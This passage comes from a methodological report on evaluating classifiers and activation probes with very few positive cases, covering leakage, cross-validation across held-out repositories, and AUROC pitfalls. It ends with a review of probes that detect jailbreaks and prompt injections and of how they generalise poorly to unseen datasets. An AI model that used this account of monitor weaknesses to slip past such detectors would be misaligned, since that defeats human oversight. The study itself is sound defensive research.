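Leakage lets the classifier benefit from information about the held-out runs. It often happens during scaling, which subtracts each activation's average and divides by its standard deviation. Researchers should compute both from the training runs alone, but using all runs usually makes little difference, because scaling ignores the labels and one held-out run barely changes an average over 120 runs.

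Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of several such mistakes on eight datasets. Scaling on all the data changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 on average. Selecting features on all the data raised it by 0.019, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set raised it by 0.015. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, studied 2,047 datasets and also found that scaling had a negligible effect. Choosing among models by their test results added 0.040. Selecting features on all the data mattered little on typical datasets, but added 0.018 on average when there was more than one feature for every ten cases.

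A dataset with four positives is far more vulnerable than these averages suggest. At least 32% of the cases in each of Sharma's datasets were positive, and a probe on 4,096 activations from 120 runs has about 34 features per case. In the earlier example of 131,072 noise features, about 131 rank all four positives above all ten negatives. If a researcher picks one of them using all 14 labels and then cross-validates it, the held-out AUROC will also be 1.0, because the feature was chosen to fit the held-out labels.

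Duplicates can be just as harmful. Suppose two of the four positives are copies of the same run, perhaps because a logging system saved it twice. Random five-fold cross-validation will put them in different groups about 81% of the time. Each copy will then help the probe recognise the other, so half of the positives no longer test whether the probe generalises. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) suggests looking for near-perfect matches between training and test cases, and grouping all versions of a case before splitting.

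Repeated attempts at one task are a weaker kind of duplicate, since they share the same instructions and files. In the single-repository case, more than 99% of random five-fold splits test every held-out positive with a model trained on at least one other positive from that repository. The harm depends on whether what the cases share also predicts the label. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of brain scans, found that repeating some people in the data always inflated performance. Splitting families between training and test sets had no effect on predictions of age and only a slight effect on predictions of attention problems.

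Keeping all attempts at a task in the same fold stops a classifier from memorising that task, but not from recognising difficult tasks in general. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues grouped their folds by task, and their predictions still did much better over all pairs than over pairs within a task.

Leakage can also come from when a monitor makes its prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor that reads the first 25% of a run, and got an AUROC of 0.630. When the predictor instead read a fixed number of turns, about as long in total, the AUROC fell to 0.566. The 25% point depends on the run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends. The cut-off therefore leaked that length, which by itself predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.614.

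### How batch correction can create a signal

Batch correction adjusts data from different laboratories, machines or projects so that their averages, and often their spreads, match. Garg (2026), in *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts*, tried to use gut bacteria to predict which cancer patients would respond to treatment. In an early analysis, he corrected all the data before cross-validation and got an AUROC of 0.995. He recognised the leakage and discarded the result. When he fitted the correction on the training patients alone, AUROCs ranged from 0.376 to 0.571 across datasets and models, and none differed significantly from chance.

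The constructed example shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose the 4,096 activations are independent random noise. A researcher wants to remove differences between repositories but preserve any difference between positives and negatives, so the correction estimates both at once from all 120 runs. In the single-repository case:

1. The correction estimates the positive repository's effect from its six negatives, because it attributes whatever sets the positives apart to the behaviour.
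2. The average of six noisy runs is not exactly zero. Subtracting it from the four positives shifts all of them in the same random direction.
3. The six negatives don't acquire this common shift, because their own noise produced the average. Subtracting it merely centres them.
4. A probe trained on three of the positives picks up the shift and recognises the fourth.

With a difference-of-means probe, the held-out positive scores more than ten standard deviations above the average negative, so the cross-validated AUROC is almost always 1.0, even though the probe does no better than chance on new data. Real activations are correlated with each other, which weakens the effect.

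If the correction ignores the labels and centres each repository, it biases the AUROC downward instead. The positive repository's runs must then average zero, so if the training positives lie to one side of zero, the held-out runs from that repository tend to lie on the other. The cross-validated AUROC in this example would be about 0.03.

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, found that estimates could be too optimistic or too pessimistic in simulated gene data with no real difference between the groups. When each group came from its own batch, cross-validation without correction gave an error rate of 0%, although the true rate was about 50%, and correction often made the results far too pessimistic. When the groups were unevenly mixed across batches, a correction that preserved group differences still left the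 results too optimistic. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, warn that this type of correction can lead to exaggerated confidence.

A 2020 study reported a distinct microbial signature for almost every type of cancer it examined. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero. They then replaced the zeros with the study's normalised values and trained classifiers to recognise each cancer. The median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%, although the original counts contained no information, because the normalisation had given many samples of the same cancer nearly identical values.

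### Checks that work with four positives

The easiest check is a baseline classifier that uses only the suspected shortcut. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models use the information they represent, compared its probes on the same folds with classifiers based on words, short strings of characters, and 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. If such a baseline also reaches an AUROC of 1.0, the probe's perfect score is no evidence that it detects anything more than the shortcut. If the baseline does badly, this rules out only that cue in the form tested.

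To test how well repository names alone predict the label, a researcher can score each run by the share of positives among the repository's other nine runs. This gives an AUROC of 0.948 in the single-repository case and 0.345 in the spread case. The name therefore explains most of the result in the single-repository case and none of it in the spread case, although the four repositories might still have something else in common.

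A length baseline is harder to judge. With four positives and 116 negatives, the AUROC of a score unrelated to the label has a standard deviation of 0.147, so a value of 0.70 could easily be chance. Four positives are also too few to fit a spline, but the researcher can plot the lengths of all 120 runs and see whether the positives cluster at particular lengths.

Another option is to train a probe to predict which repository each example came from, which requires no positives. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalent test on breast X-rays from three datasets. A linear classifier on a fixed image model identified the source almost perfectly, even though all the images had been prepared identically. If the probe can't identify the repository, a linear shortcut based on it is unlikely.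 If it can, the shortcut is available, but the original classifier may not be using it. Probes for malicious prompts have taken this kind of shortcut by learning to recognise datasets.

Matched negatives test this more directly. The researcher compares each positive only with negatives from the same repository, preferably from the same task and model. Negatives are usually easy to collect, so the comparison can include many more of them than the original data. If the positive repository in the single-repository case had 96 negatives instead of six, a score that orders its runs at random would have a 1 in 3.9 million chance of separating the four positives perfectly, instead of 1 in 210.

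If the researcher fixed the classifier before collecting the new runs, repository recognition would be a very unlikely explanation for a perfect result. That result would not show that the classifier works on positives from other repositories. Cues that vary within a task can also remain after matching. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared correct and corrupted versions of the same problems, and notes that digits, units and length could still reveal which versions were corrupted.

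With only four positives, a researcher can read all of them, along with the highest-scoring negatives. This can reveal wrong labels, copied transcripts, or that all four runs failed after the same error message and so amount to one incident. Checking the original data behind the most important features can also help. Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because the cancer classifiers relied on microbes known only from places such as the deep sea, and then found that the original counts were nearly all zero. Reading is less useful for a probe, which may use patterns in the activations that have no obvious counterpart in the text.

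Once researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can alter it and score the runs again. For example, they could replace the repository's name and file paths in each positive, run the model on the edited transcript and apply the unchanged probe to the new activations. If the scores fall to the level of the negatives, the probe depended on those details. If they stay high, the probe can identify the positives without them, though it may still rely on coding style. Adding the same details to negatives tests whether they are enough to produce a high score. An edit can also change the scores by making the transcript unnatural, so it helps to make an equally large but irrelevant edit for comparison.

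A researcher can also remove a cue from the activations. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models judge sources, a baseline using only length distinguished implausible claims about research methods from plausible ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The researchers estimated the direction in the activations that tracked length and removed it. The probe's average AUROC on subject areas it had not trained on fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explained only part of its performance. This method suits rare behaviour because every run has a length, so the researcher can estimate the direction without positives. It removes only the information about length that a linear model can use, and a probe may still pick up length through other patterns.

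## How leave-one-repository-out testing works and where it breaks

Leave-one-repository-out testing scores every run with a classifier trained only on other repositories, so a classifier that relies on one repository's coding style should lose that advantage. With only four positives, AUROC is undefined in most folds, and the result can depend heavily on how the researcher combines the folds.

### The procedure

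In the constructed example of 12 repositories with ten runs each, the procedure is:

1. Hold out all ten runs from one repository.
2. Use only the other 110 runs to make every choice that depends on data, including the scaling, features, layer, token position and settings.
3. Train the classifier on those 110 runs.
4. Score the ten held-out runs and adjust nothing afterwards.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other 11 repositories, so that every run gets one held-out score.
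6. Combine the scores into a summary figure.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation if the researcher wants to compare many layers or settings. Each candidate needs a second round of leave-one-repository-out testing among the 11 training repositories, which adds 132 training runs. When the four positives come from four repositories, some of these inner classifiers train on only two positives, and many candidates will tie. Fixing the settings in advance avoids the second round. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), a study of code changes submitted by AI agents, did this for all its models.

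Some researchers use the name "leave-one-repository-out" for a different check. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) estimated the share of variation in the time taken to resolve agents' code changes that lies between repositories, then recalculated it without each of 392 repositories in turn. Removing one particular repository lowered the estimate from 0.39 to 0.31, while 390 of the removals changed it by less than 0.01. This check shows whether a result depends heavily on a single repository, but it doesn't test a classifier on unfamiliar data.

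### What the result estimates

Leave-one-repository-out testing estimates how well a classifier built in the same way would perform on a new repository that resembles the ones sampled. It doesn't test the effect of changing anything that is the same in every fold. If one language model produced all 120 runs and every task was a bug fix, the result is no evidence about runs by other models or on other kinds of task. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* therefore used a separate split by date to test whether its predictions stayed accurate over time.

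The method also misses shortcuts that several repositories share. If a programming language sets the four positive repositories apart, a probe trained on three of them can learn to recognise the language and will then give high scores to the fourth. Holding out all four together would expose the shortcut but leave no positives to train on.

The 12 folds also test 12 different probes, none of which is the final probe that a researcher would train on all 120 runs and use. Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, illustrates with experiments that cross-validation results correlate only weakly with the performance of the particular classifier trained on the data. Cross-validation results are therefore better evidence about a training method than about one specific probe.

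### Folds without positives

In the spread case, four of the 12 folds have one positive and nine negatives in the test set. The other eight have only negatives, so their AUROC is undefined. Each of the four defined AUROCs depends on where the one positive ranks among ten runs, so it can take only ten values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one ninth. The probe in each of these four folds was trained on only three positives.

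Forman and Scholz (2010) warn in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that when a fold's AUROC is undefined, some libraries fail, while others silently skip the fold or count its AUROC as zero. If the four defined folds all have an AUROC of 1.0, the average is 1.0 when the software skips the rest and 0.33 when it counts them as zero.

Leave-one-repository-out testing can't evaluate a supervised classifier when all four positives come from the same repository. When the researcher holds out that repository, the training set consists of 110 negatives, so the classifier has no examples of the behaviour to learn from. In the other 11 folds, the classifier trains on all four positives, but the test set contains none.

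Some software will produce a number anyway. A model trained only on negatives might give every held-out run a probability of zero. If all runs in the other folds get probabilities above zero, each positive ranks below 110 negatives and ties with the six from its own repository. The AUROC over all runs is then 3/116, or 0.026. This low score only reflects the lack of positives in the training data, though it could be mistaken for evidence of a very bad classifier.

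A score fixed beforehand can still be tested, because building it doesn't require positives from these repositories. One example is a probe like the sleeper-agent detector, which is built from a question and two answers. Holding out repositories doesn't change such a score, so the researcher can apply it to all 120 runs. An anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary runs look like and flags unusual ones, can train on the 110 negatives. In both cases the positives still come from only one repository, so the result is very weak evidence about other projects.

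### Three ways to combine the folds

A pooled AUROC puts the held-out scores from all folds into one list and compares every positive with every negative. The mean of the fold AUROCs first computes an AUROC within each repository and then averages them, giving each repository equal weight. The within-repository AUROC uses the same comparisons but gives each pair equal weight:

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_r m_r n_r A_r}{\sum_r m_r n_r}$$

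Here $m_r$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of positives and negatives in repository $r$, and $A_r$ is its AUROC. Repositories without positives have zero weight.

The last two figures are equal in the spread case because each of the four repositories contributes nine pairs. They can differ if positives cluster. Suppose one repository had two positives and eight negatives, and two others each had one positive and nine negatives. If their AUROCs were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, the mean would be 0.83, but the within-repository AUROC would be 0.76 because the first repository supplies 16 of the 34 pairs.

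Differences in repository size can have a much larger effect. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) used leave-one-repository-out testing because 46% of its cases came from one project, django. If 11 other repositories shared the remaining cases equally, and positives were equally common everywhere, django would supply about 89% of the within-repository pairs. An average over folds would instead give django one twelfth of the weight. Holding django out would also remove almost half of the training data.

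An average over a few folds can depend heavily on one or two of them. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of identifying which coding agent wrote a piece of code, tested whether a classifier could recognise agents absent from its training data. Two of the five held-out agents pulled the mean AUROC up to 0.837, above the median of 0.816. In the spread case, the average covers four folds with one positive each. If three folds score 1 and the positive in the fourth ranks last in its repository, that fold scores 0 and the average is 0.75.

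### When scores from different folds are not comparable

A pooled AUROC often compares scores from different probes. In the spread case, 428 of the 464 pairs (92%) combine runs from different repositories, and therefore from different folds. These comparisons are fair only if the probes' scores are on the same scale, which training doesn't guarantee. With only three or four training positives, replacing one can change a probe's weights considerably, and so raise or lower all the scores in a fold.

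Forman and Scholz show that pooling scores across folds can lower the AUROC substantially, even with far more positives. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a category of news articles, using four-fold cross-validation on a dataset with 38 positives. The AUROCs of the four folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, with an average of 92%. When they pooled the scores, the AUROC fell to 80%. Each classifier ranked its own test articles well, but only two of the four gave scores on a similar scale.

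They recommend averaging the AUROCs of the folds unless the study also aims to test whether scores are comparable across folds. Many papers don't report whether they averaged the AUROCs or pooled the scores from all folds. Even within one version of the machine-learning package WEKA, one interface pooled the scores and another averaged the AUROCs.

For F1, which combines precision and sensitivity at a threshold, they instead recommend adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all folds and calculating F1 once. In a task with 15 positives among 1,504 articles, this gave 58%, while averaging the F1 of each fold gave 69%. In the spread case, adding up the counts also uses the eight folds without positives, which contain 80 of the 116 negatives. Those folds can't contribute to an average AUROC, but they show how often the probe raises false alarms in unfamiliar repositories.

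The next table gives the pooled and within-repository AUROC for four sets of held-out scores in the spread case. In the second row, the ranking within every fold is perfect, but two probes give such high scores that all 20 runs in two repositories without positives rank above the four positives.

| Held-out scores in the spread case | Pooled AUROC | Within-repository AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect in every fold, on the same scale | 1.000 | 1.000 |
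| Perfect in every fold, with two negative repositories shifted upward | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Minus the share of positives in the training set | 0.845 | 0.500 |
| The share of positives in the training set | 0.155 | 0.500 |

The within-repository AUROC avoids problems of scale, but it uses only 36 pairs, so a perfect result is weaker evidence than a perfect pooled AUROC on the same scale. A score fixed in advance, with a true AUROC of 0.80 in every repository and an ROC curve of the form $\text{TPR}=\text{FPR}^t$, would rank all four positives above the nine negatives in their respective repositories about 7% of the time. It would rank them above all 116 negatives 0.9% of the time. For ROC curves of this form, the lower bound on the true AUROC after a perfect result is 0.78 within repositories, compared with 0.87 for the pooled test.

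### Distributional bias

The predictors in the last two rows of the table ignore the runs they score. They can still do much better or worse than chance, because holding out a positive lowers the share of positives in the training set. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) call this effect distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*.

It is easiest to see when each fold holds out a single case. In a dataset of $N$ cases with $n_+$ positives, the share of positives in the training set is

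$$\frac{n_+-1}{N-1}\ \text{if the held-out case is positive,}\qquad \frac{n_+}{N-1}\ \text{if it is negative.}$$

The training set therefore reveals the held-out label. Austin and colleagues built a dummy predictor whose score is the negative of the share of positives in the training set. It gives every held-out positive a slightly higher score than every held-out negative, so its pooled AUROC is 1.0 on any dataset, including random data.

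Real classifiers usually err in the other direction. If a classifier finds little signal, its predictions stay close to the share of positives in its training data. Holding out a positive lowers that share, so held-out positives get slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. Austin and colleagues tested this on random features and labels, where a fair test should give an average AUROC of 0.5. Logistic regression with regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small to limit overfitting, averaged 0.23. Its AUROC was 0 with the strongest regularisation and averaged 0.48 with the weakest. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier each averaged 0.48.

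The effect is weaker with larger folds but still substantial when positives are rare. When Austin and colleagues held out four cases at a time, the dummy predictor's average AUROC was 0.76 on datasets with 50% positives and 0.88 on datasets with 10%.

In the spread case, the training set has three positives among 110 runs if the held-out repository contains a positive, and four among 110 if it doesn't. The dummy predictor therefore gives all 40 runs from the four positive repositories a score of −3/110, and the other 80 runs a lower score of −4/110. Each positive beats those 80 negatives and ties with the 36 in the positive repositories. The pooled AUROC is

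$$\frac{80+\tfrac12\times 36}{116}=0.845$$

A predictor that returns the share itself gets 18/116, or 0.155. Both get 0.5 within repositories, because every run in a fold has the same score. In the single-repository case, the dummy predictor would reach a pooled AUROC of 0.974, because its training set lacks positives only when the positive repository is held out.

A probe based on logistic regression learns an intercept, a constant that reflects how common positives are. If it learns nothing else, its log-odds are ln(3/107) in the four folds that hold out a positive and ln(4/106) in the rest, a difference of 0.30. The effect on the AUROC depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. If uninformative scores are normally distributed around those values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the pooled AUROC averages about 0.17. With a standard deviation of 1, it averages 0.44. If the probe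 scores positives several units above negatives, a difference of 0.30 will rarely change their order.

Results on real data fit this pattern. Austin and colleagues compared ordinary leave-one-out testing with a corrected version on 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases. Logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.74 with the ordinary method and 0.81 with the corrected one. On several datasets the ordinary method gave an AUROC of 0, while the corrected method never gave one below 0.4. The two methods generally agreed when the AUROC was close to 1. In four published medical analyses, the correction raised the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021.

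Distributional bias is therefore more likely to hide a useful probe than to make a useless one look perfect. It can also affect the choice of settings. In data on side effects of cancer treatment, ordinary leave-one-out testing favoured much weaker regularisation than the corrected version did, because the bias affects weakly regularised models less. A researcher who tunes a probe with ordinary leave-one-out testing may therefore choose one that overfits.

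According to a reply in *Recent paper*, a discussion of the study on the forum for the statistics software Stan, statisticians have long known about the bias. The bias is smaller, according to the same reply, for measures that score each predicted probability separately than for AUROC or accuracy.

### Rebalancing and rescaling

Austin and colleagues propose rebalancing the training sets to correct this. In leave-one-out testing, the researcher also removes one randomly chosen training case with the opposite label to the held-out case. Each training set then lacks one positive and one negative, so the ratio of positives to negatives is the same in all of them. On random data, the dummy predictor's AUROC falls to 0.5, and logistic regression's AUROC no longer differs significantly from 0.5.

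An earlier version of the paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), extends this to larger folds. The simple extension removes one training case of the opposite label for every held-out case. That is impossible in the spread case, because a fold with ten held-out negatives would require the removal of ten positives. A more economical version corrects only for the part of a fold that varies. Every repository in the spread case has at least nine negatives, so only the tenth run needs balancing:

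| Held-out repository | Training set before | Remove | Training set after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a positive | 3 positives, 107 negatives | 1 negative | 3 positives, 106 negatives |
| Contains only negatives | 4 positives, 106 negatives | 1 positive | 3 positives, 106 negatives |

Every probe now trains on three positives. The four folds that test a positive change little, since they already had only three for training. The other eight lose a quarter of their training positives, so their probes may give more negatives a high score. The result also depends on which positive the researcher removes in each of those eight folds. Repeating the procedure with different random removals and averaging the AUROCs reduces this noise.

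Rebalancing doesn't help when all the positives are in one repository. Holding out that repository leaves a training set with no positives, so matching the share of positives would mean removing them from every other training set too. In other cases, rebalancing removes only the systematic shift in scores caused by differences in the share of positives, and the scores of different probes still aren't on a common scale. A within-repository AUROC doesn't need the correction, because adding a constant to every score in a fold doesn't change their order.

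Austin and colleagues advise against rescaling each fold's scores by subtracting the average score on the training set and dividing by the standard deviation, because this can make a useless classifier look good. With a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training case, rescaling produced AUROCs above 0.8 on random data with classes of very unequal size.

For example, suppose that in the spread case this classifier gives all 120 held-out runs a score of 0, detecting nothing. On its training runs it reproduces the labels, because the most similar case to each run is the run itself. Its average training score is 3/110 in the positive folds and 4/110 in the others. Rescaling turns a held-out score of 0 into −0.167 in the positive folds and −0.194 in the rest, which raises the pooled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.845, the same as for the dummy predictor. Readers who see a high pooled AUROC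 should therefore check whether the researchers rescaled the scores fold by fold.

### Leave-pair-out testing

A user who applies one threshold to many projects needs scores that are comparable across repositories. The within-repository AUROC doesn't test this, and the pooled AUROC mixes differences between repositories with differences between probes. Leave-pair-out testing solves the problem by comparing two runs only when the same probe scored both.

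For each positive $i$ and negative $j$, the researcher holds out both, trains a probe on everything else and checks whether it ranks them correctly:

$$A_{\text{LPO}}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}S\big(f_{-ij}(p_i),\,f_{-ij}(q_j)\big)$$

$f_{-ij}$ is the probe trained without runs $i$ and $j$, and $S$ scores each pair as in the ordinary AUROC. Every training set lacks one positive and one negative, so the share of positives is always the same. Yousef treats this as the natural form of leave-one-out testing for AUROC. He also notes that averaging AUROC over folds gives a more variable estimate, because it compares only cases from the same fold and so uses fewer pairs.

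Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, describe leave-pair-out estimates as almost unbiased. They tested the method on simulated samples of 30 cases, including some with only three positives, and on medical data. The method compares the two cases in each pair but doesn't rank all the cases together, so the researcher can't draw an ROC curve.

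The tournament version of leave-pair-out testing ranks the cases by holding out every possible pair, including pairs with the same label, and counting how many comparisons each case wins. For 120 runs, this means training 7,140 probes instead of 464. The comparisons can also be inconsistent: run A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Many such cycles suggest that small changes in the training data alter the probe considerably.

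Ordinary leave-pair-out testing would let the probe train on other runs from the same repositories. To prevent this, the researcher can hold out both runs' entire repositories. In the spread case, this works as follows:

- To compare two runs from the same repository, hold out that repository. This requires four probes and covers 36 pairs.
- To compare a positive with a negative from a repository without positives, hold out both repositories. This requires 32 probes, each trained on three positives, and covers 320 pairs.
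- To compare a positive with a negative from another positive repository, hold out both. This requires six probes, each trained on only two positives, and covers 108 pairs.

With 42 probes, the researcher can compare all 464 pairs, using the same probe to score both runs in each pair. The dummy predictor gets exactly 0.5 because it gives both runs the same score. A shortcut shared by the positive repositories, such as a programming language, can still raise the result. If all the positives come from one repository, this method also fails, because holding out that repository leaves no positives to train on.

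### Why fold results are not independent

AUROCs from different folds are not independent because their training sets overlap, though researchers often treat them as independent when computing a standard error from the variation between folds. In the constructed example, any two training sets share 100 of their 110 runs. When the four positives are in four different repositories, any two of the four informative folds share two of their three training positives. Each positive is a test case in one of these folds and a training case in the other three, so one mislabelled positive could affect all four AUROCs.

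Suppose that the results of $K$ folds each have variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have correlation $\rho$. The true variance of their mean, and the average value of the usual estimate, are

$$\text{true: }\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(K-1)\rho]}{K},\qquad \text{estimated: }\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K}$$

When fold scores are positively correlated, their mean varies more but the scores differ less from one another, so estimating the mean's variance from the spread between folds gives too low a value. With four folds and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is twice the estimate, and an interval based on the estimate is about 30% too narrow.

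The fold results alone aren't enough to correct for this. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that the results provide a mean and a spread, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, the variance and the correlation. A large variance with a high correlation can produce the same spread as a smaller variance with no correlation. Yousef likewise notes that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists for cross-validation.

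Zeng and colleagues reviewed 210 biomedical studies that used statistical tests on fold results to compare classifiers, and found that 97% had used a test that assumes the folds are independent. In simulations where two classifiers were equally good, the most common tests found a significant difference about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, instead of the intended 5%. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times with different splits and treated all the results as independent, the rate rose to 77%, because the repeats added results but no new cases.

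Leave-one-repository-out testing can split the data in only one way, so a researcher can't choose a split that gives better results. The researcher can still retrain the probes with different random seeds, but the 12 repositories and four positives stay the same.

As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the data into random halves, cross-validating separately within each half and repeating this with many splits. The two halves of a split share no cases, so their results are independent, and the researcher can estimate both the variance and the correlation. With four positives, however, each half has at best two, so each probe would train on one positive and test on the other. If all the fold AUROCs are 1.0, the estimated variance is zero, and multiplying it by a correction still gives zero, however accurate the correlation estimate is.

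### An interval for cross-validated AUROC

LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015), in *Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates*, developed an interval that doesn't require retraining. It uses an influence curve, which measures how strongly each case affects the estimate. For a case in fold $v$, whose AUROC is $A_v$, the influence is

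$$D_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{n}{n_+}\,(\text{share of the fold's negatives that score below case } i-A_v) & \text{if } i \text{ is positive}\\[2ex]\dfrac{n}{n_-}\,(\text{share of the fold's positives that score above case } i-A_v) & \text{if } i \text{ is negative}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the total number of cases. With folds of equal size, the squared standard error is the sum of all the $D_i^2$ divided by $n^2$. This is close to applying the DeLong formula within each fold.

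The method works well for large samples. In simulations with balanced classes, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92–93% of the time with 1,000 cases and 94–95% of the time with 5,000 or more. It takes less than half a second to run on 100,000 cases.

When the AUROC is 1.0 in every fold, all the influences are zero and the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0, as it does with the DeLong formula and the bootstrap.

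In the spread case, the interval can have zero width even when the result isn't perfect. A fold with one positive has an AUROC equal to the share of negatives that this positive outscores, so the positive's own influence is always zero. Suppose three positives rank first in their repositories and the fourth ranks last, giving fold AUROCs of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and a mean of 0.75. In the fourth fold, the positive scores below every negative, so every share is 0, and so is $A_v$. Every influence is again zero, and the method gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.75, even though the fold AUROCs range from 0 to 1.

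LeDell and colleagues also provide a version for repeated measurements, such as several visits by each patient, that keeps each patient's data in one fold. For runs grouped by repository, this version would need several repositories in each fold. With only one, the influences of its positives add up to zero, as do those of its negatives, because $A_v$ is the average of their shares. The standard error is then zero whatever the AUROC, even if each repository contains hundreds of positives.

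## What held-out-group tests of probes and agents have found

Researchers have tested classifiers on held-out datasets, scenarios, AI agents and code repositories. AUROC usually falls on a new group, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to one so large that negatives tend to score higher than positives.

### Prompt-attack probes on unseen datasets

Fomin tested probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks that try to talk a model out of its safety training, and prompt injections that hide instructions in emails or other text an AI agent reads. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two of these because they shared a system prompt, leaving 17 groups.

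For each group, Fomin trained a logistic regression on activations from the other 16 datasets and scored the held-out prompts. The AUROCs below pool the scores from all folds.

| Model | Ordinary five-fold cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two AUROCs in the last row differ by 16.9. The true gaps may be slightly larger for the Gemma and Qwen models, because Fomin chose their layers and token positions by accuracy on the held-out datasets. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on fresh prompts from six of its training datasets, so testing on fresh prompts doesn't reveal the problem if they come from familiar sources.

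The 95% interval for the Llama probe's held-out AUROC is 0.911 to 0.915, calculated with the DeLong formula. This formula treats the 105,034 prompts as independent, so the interval ignores differences between datasets, which are large. At a fixed threshold, accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The standard deviation across the 17 datasets was about 16 points, so the average accuracy of 80.6% is uncertain by roughly 8 points in either direction as an estimate for new datasets.

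Which datasets are difficult also depends on the model. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

### How far single-class datasets explain the gap

Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. A feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label of every prompt in it. Based on the class counts, a classifier that identified each prompt's dataset and scored the prompt by that dataset's share of malicious prompts would have an AUROC of 0.974, even if it could not tell malicious from benign prompts within a dataset. The AUROC would be this high because about 98% of the positive-negative pairs combine prompts from different datasets.

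A classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 89.1% of the time on the probe's activations and 96.6% of the time on sparse-autoencoder features from an earlier layer.

Fomin replies that the gap also appears in mixed datasets, so it isn't an artefact of single-class ones. On five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower with the dataset held out than in ordinary cross-validation, with gaps of 3.4 to 22.2 points. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Fomin argues that the overall gap may understate the problem, since it includes benign datasets on which both methods give almost perfect accuracy.

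This reply shows that the gap also occurs on mixed test sets, but single-class datasets in training may still contribute to it. When Fomin holds out a mixed dataset, 11 of the 16 training datasets still have only one class, so the probe can still learn to recognise sources instead of attacks. Training and testing only on the mixed datasets would show whether the gap remains without single-class data.

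The reply also relies on accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall even if the ranking stays good. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the loss probably comes from scores shifting between datasets. But ranking also suffered on at least some datasets, as AUROC within a held-out dataset ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six mixed datasets.

The reply's claim that including BIPIA raises the average gap from 12.5 to 41.1 points doesn't fit the main results. If the average weights datasets by size, accuracy on BIPIA would have to fall by about 91 points. The main results give the probe 63.1% accuracy on BIPIA, so it can't have fallen by more than 37 points. The 41.1-point figure may come from a different layer or classifier, and the 12.5-point figure is safer to use.

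Holding out datasets did not remove all leakage either. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all among the benign-only sources. When one of these datasets is the test set, copies of its prompts remain in the training data and can make the probe look slightly better on benign prompts than it is.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features cause trouble, Fomin trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features and measured how much each feature's weight changes when a dataset is missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on all datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

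$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. If retention is near 0, the feature's weight almost vanishes when one particular dataset is left out, and if it is negative, the weight changes sign. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma 3 27B.

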